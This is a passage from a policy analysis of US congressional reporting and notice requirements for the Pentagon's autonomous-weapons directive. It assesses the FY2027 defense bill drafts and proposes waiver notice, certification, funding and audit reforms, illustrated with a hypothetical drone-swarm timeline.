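Maven would not appear on a list of autonomous weapons because people still approved the targets. A House draft of the next defense law would extend the directive to mission planning. An analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* said this would be a "big change". Autonomous weapons are only one of the military uses of AI that can harm civilians, according to Just Security. Even if the mandates had covered Maven, the committees would have learned that officials had approved it, but not that its data were out of date.

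The Pentagon can also weaken a review without changing the directive. The office it chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to GAO findings reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut its operational testing office by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports. The directive's requirement for realistic testing is less effective if few people are left to run or check the tests. Neither vacancies nor budget cuts trigger a notice to Congress, though Congress does see the budget.

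The 5 November version of Hegseth's counter-drone memo tells senior officials to record any delay or denial of their requests to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a joint task force (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). This puts some of the burden of explanation on whoever insists on a review, such as a lawyer or safety official, whereas Section 1061 puts it on whoever skips one. The memo also changed how completed legal reviews reach the Pentagon's general counsel. Vincent's account does not mention Directive 3000.09, and the exemption for supervised base defenses would cover many counter-drone systems anyway.

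Reorganizations also fall outside the mandates. In June 2026 Hegseth used a memo to create a single manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems (Williams (2026), in *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is supposed to buy robotic weapons and field them quickly across the armed forces (Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Such changes can affect autonomy policy a good deal because they determine whose opinion counts when officials choose between speed and more testing.

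But the Pentagon plans to consult Congress about the command in advance. A new unified combatant command needs a statute, and an internal memo of 30 November set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for conferring with Congress on the command's powers. The Senate Armed Services Committee had already proposed a robotics and autonomous systems command in June, so officials could expect some sympathy. If Congress doesn't legislate, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo (Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

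### Did the mandates do nothing?

A critic could argue that Congress passed three laws about the directive and policy loosened anyway. The January memo made speed a priority, the Pentagon punished a supplier for refusing to let its models run autonomous weapons, and the president then ordered a rewrite of the directive. On this view, the duty to tell Congress made no difference because the administration had already decided what it wanted.

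The critic is right that no known decision was changed, delayed or withdrawn because of a mandate. But the argument is about AI policy in general, while Section 251 requires notice of changes to the directive. As far as outsiders can tell, the directive's text hasn't changed since January 2023, so Section 251 may never have applied in its almost three years as law. If it hasn't, it can't have failed in the ordinary sense, although Congress may have tied the duty to the wrong event.

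Although policy loosened during these years, the mandates might have prevented something worse, such as a quiet repeal of the senior review. Evidence of this would be hard to recognize from outside the Pentagon, but the best candidate is the missed deadline. Officials may have held back the new directive to avoid defending it before the committees, or because the next defense law might force them to rewrite it within a year. Either would be an example of anticipated reaction. They may equally have been busy with a war and a reorganization, and Pentagon offices are often late. No official has publicly connected the delay with section 251, and it would be a mistake to credit the law for it.

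The record offers only weak support for another possibility, that the mandates pushed decisions into less visible forms, as reporting rules on executive orders seem to have done. Officials had an obvious reason to use contracts and strategy memos, because these are the normal way to buy AI models. And when the president wanted the directive changed, he ordered it in a published memorandum that named the directive, which someone trying to avoid section 251 would not have done.

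Any anticipated reaction would also depend on what officials think Congress wants, and Congress has not been hostile to these weapons. At a Senate hearing on the 2027 budget, the Republican Joni Ernst discussed a request for $55 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops drones and autonomous weapons and had $225 million the year before. Army Times' *Pentagon policy isn't keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* reports that she worried the directive had not been designed for AI-driven targeting at this pace, but did not attack the increase. The Senate committee's draft urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, while also seeking to write the existing review process into law. An official who read both would expect Congress to resist abolishing the review but to object very little to building more weapons.

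### Did they lead Congress toward stricter rules?

On a more favorable reading, members of Congress who had asked for notice may have come to see that notice was not enough. Congress passed the three notice laws before a Senate committee approved substantive limits in June 2026. Basumallik and colleagues call section 1061 a "prime example" of Congress building on earlier requirements through the annual defense law.

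Other explanations fit the timing better. In March, soon after the break with Anthropic, Senator Slotkin's office presented a bill to prohibit three military uses of AI (*AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager*, 2026). Gizmodo linked a group of Democratic bills to the same dispute and quoted Senator Adam Schiff saying that "the past few months" had shown the need for guardrails. The school strike gave others a reason to act. At the budget hearing, Slotkin responded to a problem the Anthropic dispute had made famous, saying that a private company should not decide the rules and that Congress had a role in setting limits.

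The Senate legislation was almost certainly in preparation before the president issued NSPM-11, though the memorandum probably made it look more urgent. The bill that the Senate committee largely adopted came out on 8 June, three days after the memorandum, and the committee finished its work on 10 June. That is very little time to draft legislation with so much technical detail.

If the reports had driven the change, their contents would probably have appeared in the debate. A senator arguing for stricter rules could have used the unclassified yearly list to say, for example, "the Pentagon approved six of these last year and waived review for two". None of the public arguments described here includes such a figure. This suggests that news stories mainly drove the change, but it is not conclusive, because members may have had the list and chosen not to quote it, or discussed it in private.

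A smaller effect seems more plausible, which is that the mandates helped Congress draft later legislation. In April, the Congressional Research Service told members what existing law required, listing sections 251 and 1066, and set out ways to go further. Congress could write the directive's requirements into law, add more notices, or restrict money. Committee staff had already drafted three provisions about the directive and knew how its reviews and waivers worked, which would have saved them time when members suddenly wanted a bill. That helps explain why the Senate draft borrowed so much from the directive, although staff could have borrowed from it anyway, since it is public.

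The committee's Republican majority included the text, which is based on a bill by the Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, in its main draft. The Arms Control Association notes that the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" had always been in the directive. Republicans could therefore back it as existing Pentagon policy without needing a report of misconduct. By contrast, the advocacy group ARI (2026) warned the same committees that the directive does not define the phrase and that officials can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress. A duty to brief the committees 30 days later does not resolve that complaint.

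### What would have happened without them?

If Congress had passed none of the three mandates, the January memo, the contract terms and the dispute with Anthropic would very likely have turned out the same, because no autonomy notice was due at any point. Members would also have learned of NSPM-11 on the same day, and Gallego could have written the same letter.

Without section 251, the Pentagon would probably still publish its new directive, but it could refuse to explain it. The committees can always invite an official to testify, so the law mainly removes the need to ask. At the budget hearing, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told senators without any statutory deadline that the policy "absolutely needs updating". The law may become more valuable because Michael expects the policy to change more often than it used to, and the president has ordered a review every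 year. CSIS observes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before. If the reviews lead to changes, a briefing duty that was not triggered for three years could start to apply annually.

Losing sections 1066 and 1061 would matter more, because the committees would have no regular way to learn which weapons had gone through review or received a waiver. Both laws may have given the committees useful information that outsiders have not seen. The claim that the mandates did nothing depends heavily on the assumption that the laws provided no such information.

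Horowitz, who oversaw the last rewrite, doesn't seem to think that restraint depends on notices. He told NOTUS that possible changes to the directive did not worry him much, because he trusted the military to insist on weapons that work. He saw a role for Congress in passing legislation centered on human decisions about force. His confidence deserves some weight, because commanders don't want drones that might attack the wrong side. It is less reassuring about errors that harm foreign civilians, and he has an interest in defending a document he helped write. He said he drafted the directive to adapt to new technology. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, was more doubtful, and told the same outlet that new inventions could make any policy outdated within six months.

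The second yearly report on autonomous weapons is due on 31 December 2026, and the Pentagon is supposed to confer with Congress about its new command by the same date. Officials have a strong reason to hold those talks on time because they need a law for the command, but they need nothing from the committees in return for the report.

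## What would give the autonomy mandates more force?

Congress could strengthen the autonomy mandates by requiring earlier notice, requiring notice of more decisions, or making something conditional on the notice. Most of the 2026 proposals would instead set standards for the weapons themselves. These include two drafts of the FY2027 NDAA and several separate bills, none of which seems to have become law by early December.

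### Where the FY2027 defense bill stands

The House passed its version, H.R. 8800, by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026. Most Democrats opposed it because of the Iran war, as Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version, S. 4784, for the same reason a week earlier, and on 23 July senators withdrew the motion to take it up, according to BillTrack50 (2026). The House had also arranged to attach a voter identification bill, but Republican leaders in the Senate said they lacked the votes for it.

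In October, business lobbyists were still writing to the leaders of both armed services committees about the annual defense authorization bill (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). Democrats then did well in the November elections, and the presumed next chair of the House committee was talking about a $1 trillion cap on defense spending, according to McDougall (*Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, 2026). Republicans had only a couple of weeks to pass what they could before a Democratic majority took over, according to Brest (*The GOP's national security lame-duck priorities*, 2026). Congress had not settled the year's spending bills either (Beinart, *Coons*, 2026).

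No compromise between the two versions seemed to be public by early December. I found none on the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page or in a handful of news searches, although negotiators may have agreed on a text without releasing it. The watchdog group POGO, on an undated page, calls the bill "almost done". A late finish would be normal, since last year's NDAA became law on 18 December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. But if Congress doesn't finish before the new members take their seats on 3 January, both versions lapse and the committees must start again.

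### What the drafts would change

The Senate draft would write the directive's review process into law. The Arms Control Association reports that it would also require autonomous weapons to let operators supervise and stop them, to have fail-safes for manual control, and to keep records of how they selected targets. A new repository would collect data on failures, unintended behavior and near misses. This would address a gap in the present mandates, under which the committees should learn that officials approved a weapon but not how it performed afterward.

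Most of this text comes from the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, Senators Coons and Reed's bill to put the rules into the permanent US Code as a new section 4577 of title 10. The committee also took substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly. According to a report in Small Wars Journal, Kelly's amendment would stop the Pentagon from removing people from the chain of decisions that leads to a strike, effectively overriding the president's order to rewrite the directive. That probably overstates the amendment's effect, because the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" already allows a weapon to choose its own targets. The committee voted 18 to 9 to send the whole bill to the Senate. Kelly voted against it, citing its cost.

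The House draft is much more deferential. According to Basumallik and colleagues, it would require the Pentagon to update its policy within a year and include procedures for identifying the people who authorize, supervise and end an autonomous weapon's use of force. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the draft did nothing to strengthen human oversight. One useful side effect is that a new version of the directive would oblige the Pentagon to brief the committees under section 251.

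Kelly's bill and three others would each go further in some respect. Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026) calls for a certification by the Pentagon's director of operational testing, who would also have to publish test standards for AI in autonomous weapons within 18 months. Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) would also cover some semi-autonomous weapons. Representative Don Beyer's *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026) would require human command responsibility for AI-enabled systems as well as autonomous weapons. A bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban using AI to target nuclear weapons.

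| Proposal | What it adds | Weakness it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Senate NDAA | Review process and design standards in law | The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive |
| Senate NDAA | Repository of failures and near misses | The yearly lists show approvals, not performance |
| House NDAA | New policy within a year, with named responsibility | It can be unclear who answers for an attack |
| Kelly bill | Certification by the testing director, and retesting after major software changes | The Pentagon decides whether a change needs a new review |
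| Schiff bill | Rules for semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend targets | A change of label takes a weapon out of the review |

### Notice before a waiver, and again when it is extended

Basumallik and colleagues think the future of waivers is unclear because the Senate draft does not directly address them. An official normally can't set aside a legal requirement unless the law allows it, so if Congress writes the senior review into law without the waiver, the Deputy Secretary may lose the power to skip the review, even in a war. Pentagon lawyers could reply that Congress adopted the directive's process as it stood, including the waiver. Congress could settle the question by writing the waiver into the law with conditions.

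Advance notice would strengthen the mandates most. A 15-day report-and-wait rule would let the committees raise concerns before a waiver took effect, instead of learning about it up to 30 days afterward.

Waivers can also outlast the date in the original notice. The Pentagon has to give the "anticipated duration", but nothing in section 1061 clearly requires a second letter if officials extend the waiver. Basumallik and colleagues point out that waivers from earlier years might not appear in later yearly reports either. They propose a new notice whenever a waiver runs past its expected end, and regular updates on any waiver without an end date. This would take little work, because the Pentagon would already have the first letter and would mainly have to explain why the waiver was still needed.

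### A drone swarm under two rules

Suppose a commander wants 200 attack drones that search a strait for enemy boats and choose which to attack without an operator. The drones have not been through senior review. On 1 March 2027, the Deputy Secretary is ready to waive that review until 31 August.

If Congress replaced section 1061 with a 15-day rule, no waiver would take effect until 15 days after the committees received notice. In an emergency, the Deputy Secretary could start the waiver immediately by signing a statement of the facts that made waiting dangerous. The committees would then have to receive the notice within 48 hours, and the waiver would end after 60 days unless the Pentagon had given ordinary notice by then and waited the 15 days.

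| Date | Present law | 15-day rule | 15-day rule, emergency exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Waiver takes effect | Committees receive notice | Waiver takes effect |
| 3 March | | | Last day to notify the committees |
| 16 March | | Waiver takes effect | |
| 31 March | Last day to notify the committees | | |
| 15 April | | | Last day for ordinary notice to avoid a gap |
| 30 April | | | Waiver ends unless the Pentagon gave that notice |
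| 16 August | | Last day for notice of an extension | Same, if the waiver is still running |
| 31 August | Officials can extend the waiver, with no clear duty to report it | Waiver ends or continues | Same |
| 31 December | Waiver appears in the yearly list | Same | Same |

Under present law, the committees may learn from a letter on 31 March that the swarm has been operating for a month. The letter describes the drones, the reason for the waiver and its expected end in August. Members can hold a hearing, restrict money in the next defense bill, or ask the Pentagon to end the waiver early. They can also ask how the drones have performed, which nobody could have told them on 1 March, but they can't do anything about an attack that has already happened.

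Under the 15-day rule, Congress is very unlikely to pass a law before 16 March, and the president could veto it. The 15 days are more useful for bargaining. Committee staff could get a classified briefing and learn, for example, that operators have never tested the command that recalls the whole swarm. The chair could then ask the Deputy Secretary to require that test first, or to limit the drones to one unit and one stretch of water. The Deputy Secretary could accept either condition without giving up the operation. A Pentagon official who already wanted the test could cite the committee's questions during those two weeks.

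If the committees do nothing, the waiver takes effect as planned. The Deputy Secretary could also ignore their questions and wait out the 15 days, since the rule gives the committees time to respond but no vote on the waiver.

With the emergency exception, the drones can fight on 1 March, and the committees learn of it 28 days sooner than the present law guarantees. The 15 April deadline matters more, because the Pentagon has to justify the waiver again by then, after six weeks of operations, to keep the swarm in service without a break. The committees could ask how often the drones had attacked the wrong boat and how often an operator had stepped in. If the record was poor, officials would have to defend renewing the waiver before they had decided to do so, when a committee could influence them more easily than after the decision.

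Officials could easily use the emergency exception for every waiver, since every waiver already requires "urgent military need". Emergency declarations for arms sales have become much more common since 2019. Congress would have to define the emergency more narrowly, perhaps as fighting that is under way or expected within 15 days. An administration that denies that its drone strikes count as hostilities under the War Powers Resolution would find it awkward to sign a statement that such fighting exists or is expected. Congress would also need to allow only one emergency start for each weapon, or the Deputy Secretary could declare a second emergency on 30 April.

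### What should an official have to sign?

Certification would make a named person responsible for the claims in a notice. The prisoner transfers and the Open Skies withdrawal suggest that it has more force when events could prove those claims false. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) includes a weak certification requirement. To waive a rule on companies that share software flaws with hostile countries, the Secretary only has to certify that a purchase "is required in the national interest of the United States". That requirement would be unlikely to stop a Secretary who wanted the purchase.

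Kelly's bill is more demanding. It would require the testing director to certify that a weapon has passed tests of its security, safety and reliability, and that it allows for "ultimate human responsibility", which is vague. The weapon would need retesting after any significant software update or change in its environment. For the swarm, a Deputy Secretary could certify that lawyers have finished their review and that operators have recalled the drones in a live test. A waiver doesn't remove the duties to test a weapon and review its legality, so such a certificate would mostly confirm work the department must do anyway.

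### Money for overdue reports

The Senate bill relies heavily on funding fences. One section would withhold a quarter of the travel budget of the Secretary's office until the department delivers seven sets of overdue or required documents. These include a progress report on cyber cooperation that was due on 31 December 2024, almost a year and a half before the committee reported the bill in June 2026. Four more sections limit travel money, and two of them apply specifically to the under secretary for research and engineering, one of the officials who can request an autonomy waiver.

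The seven items do not include the yearly list of autonomous weapons. Its absence is weak evidence about whether the Pentagon delivered it, because the section appears among provisions on Asia and the Pacific. Congress could add the list to a fence like this with one line.

The travel fence in the dispute over the boat-strike videos worked only partly, if at all. Congress could withhold money until GAO confirms that the list is complete, so that a thin report would not release it. It could also withhold money that matters more than the Secretary's travel budget. Withholding even 1% of the $55 billion requested for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group would hold up $550 million without stopping the program. Members who want the drones would resist this more than a cut to the Secretary's travel. But *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field 2026) describes relations between Congress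 and the Pentagon as strained in the summer of 2026 over the Iran war and the dismissal of senior officers, so members may be readier than usual to try it.

### Who could check the lists?

Withholding funds or requiring a certificate can't reveal a weapon that Pentagon staff have classified as exempt. Someone outside the program has to review the classification, and GAO is the obvious candidate because it works for Congress. GAO could sample, say, 30 weapons that staff have labeled semi-autonomous, read the recorded reasons, and report how many labels it doubted. Congress would have to ask for this review specifically, since GAO did not look for missing agreements when it audited the State Department's reporting.

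Such audits need defending too. The same Senate bill would repeal a requirement for GAO to review missile defense programs.

The testing office knows more about whether a weapon works. Under the Senate draft, it would have to ensure that autonomous weapons perform as expected in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt. But it is part of the Pentagon, and after the proposed two-thirds budget cut it might approve weapons it had barely examined, or delay good ones for lack of staff. Congress can reject the cut, and a duty to certify every autonomous weapon would give it a strong reason to. If Congress adds the duty but accepts the cut, certification may well be poor evidence that a weapon works.

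### Decisions that never reach the directive

The January 2026 strategy memo and the Maven targeting software both fell outside the mandates, for different reasons. The memo changed policy without changing the directive. Congress could require notice of any department-wide order or standard contract term that changes who must approve, test or supervise a weapon, or that removes a supplier's limits on autonomous use. This requirement would have covered the "any lawful use" clause, but it would also cover many routine documents, which might make an important memo easy for the committees to miss.

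Maven is harder to cover. Schiff's bill applies to a semi-autonomous weapon that uses AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets or courses of action". That description seems to fit Maven, but this definition covers only weapons, and software at a headquarters arguably isn't one. A rule meant to cover Maven should name decision-support software directly. The House provision is a better starting point because its title, in a House Armed Services Committee draft, refers to "Autonomous and Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems".

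Congress would learn more about software like Maven from reports of errors than from notices of approval. The same House draft includes a program for reporting AI incidents, and the Senate bill would create its own repository. Either would inform the committees only if they could read the reports or someone were required to alert them.

The Senate bill offers a template for such an alert. If a large AI contractor reports a security incident involving its models, the Secretary would have seven days to tell the armed services committees what happened, which model it affected, how serious it might be and what the department was doing about it. More briefings would follow as facts emerged. If this rule and the rule on waiver notices both applied, the committees would hear about an incident at an AI company within a week but might wait a month to hear that officials had waived the review of a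 weapon. Congress could easily extend the seven-day rule to serious failures of autonomous weapons.

### Would binding standards make the reports unnecessary?

Standards in law have a large advantage over notices because they apply even if no committee member reads a notice. The Pentagon could not abolish a legally required senior review by reissuing the directive, because it would first have to persuade Congress. The Senate draft also bans the use of autonomy or AI in the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and that ban would apply without any report.

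The main rule on conventional weapons is looser. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes it as forbidding lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". Congress would control the wording, but Pentagon lawyers would still decide what "appropriate" means for the swarm. The technical requirements are easier to enforce, because an auditor can check whether a drone has a working stop command. The GovInfo version of Kelly's bill also requires records of the target data, the weapon's decision logic and the operator's actions, sufficient for investigators to review an attack afterward.

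Even with precise standards, someone has to discover breaches. Courts are unlikely to help, since the people harmed by a badly tested weapon would rarely be able to sue. The committees would still depend on notices, incident reports or audits to learn whether the Pentagon was obeying the law. Standards would make those documents more useful, though. Today, a letter about a waiver reports a departure from the Pentagon's own policy, which officials can change when they like. If Congress wrote the review into law, the letter would report a departure from the law, and a waiver without the required notice could be invalid.

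### Speed, secrecy and the case for expiry dates

The strongest argument against a waiting period is that it could delay a fix needed by soldiers under attack. An enemy can change its jamming or its drones within weeks, and people may die during a 15-day wait. The exception covers that case, though officials will sometimes abuse it. For less urgent waivers, the waiting period could often add almost no delay, because the Pentagon could notify the committees when an official requests the waiver. The 15 days would then run while lawyers read the file and the unit packed and shipped the drones. A requirement to retest after software changes could cause more delay. If the swarm got a significant update every month and each retest took six weeks, it would never be certified. The law would need to say which updates require a retest, or let testers approve small ones from a simulation.

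Secrecy is a better reason to restrict who reads a notice than to delay sending it. A public letter saying that 200 unreviewed drones are on their way to a particular strait would help the enemy, but the committees can read those details in a classified annex, as they can now. The public could get a count, such as "three waivers in force, the longest for 12 months", from which an enemy would learn almost nothing about any one waiver. The Senate bill already takes this approach with a yearly report on competition in AI, and would require the Pentagon to post a releasable version on its website. If there are very few autonomous weapons, even a change in the count from zero to one could reveal something, so Congress might let the department publish it a few months late.

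Staff time is a weaker objection to waiver notices than to reporting in general, because the Pentagon probably grants few waivers and officials must write down their reasons anyway. The Senate bill also has a section repealing older reporting requirements, so Congress could drop a report that nobody reads in exchange for a new notice. But under the broader triggers, notice of every relevant memo, or of every program that recommends a course of action, would take up a lot of time for both the Pentagon and Congress.

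Definitions are the most serious problem for the binding standards. A law that describes today's autonomous weapons in detail may cover the wrong systems in three years, and Congress can be slow to fix it. Basumallik and colleagues suggest a sunset clause, which would end the rules after one or two years unless Congress renewed them. The Pentagon could report what had gone wrong in practice, and Congress would have a deadline for responding.

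But an expiry date on the standards favors those who would rather have no rule. If Congress is deadlocked when the standards expire, as it was over the defense bill for much of 2026, the Pentagon can escape them just by waiting. Congress could instead make the standards permanent and put the expiry date on the power to waive them. Officials who wanted to keep that power would have to ask Congress to renew it every two years, which would give them a reason to provide a complete list of the waivers they had granted. The power could lapse during a war because of an unrelated dispute, such as one over voter identification, but a short automatic extension during hostilities would reduce that risk.
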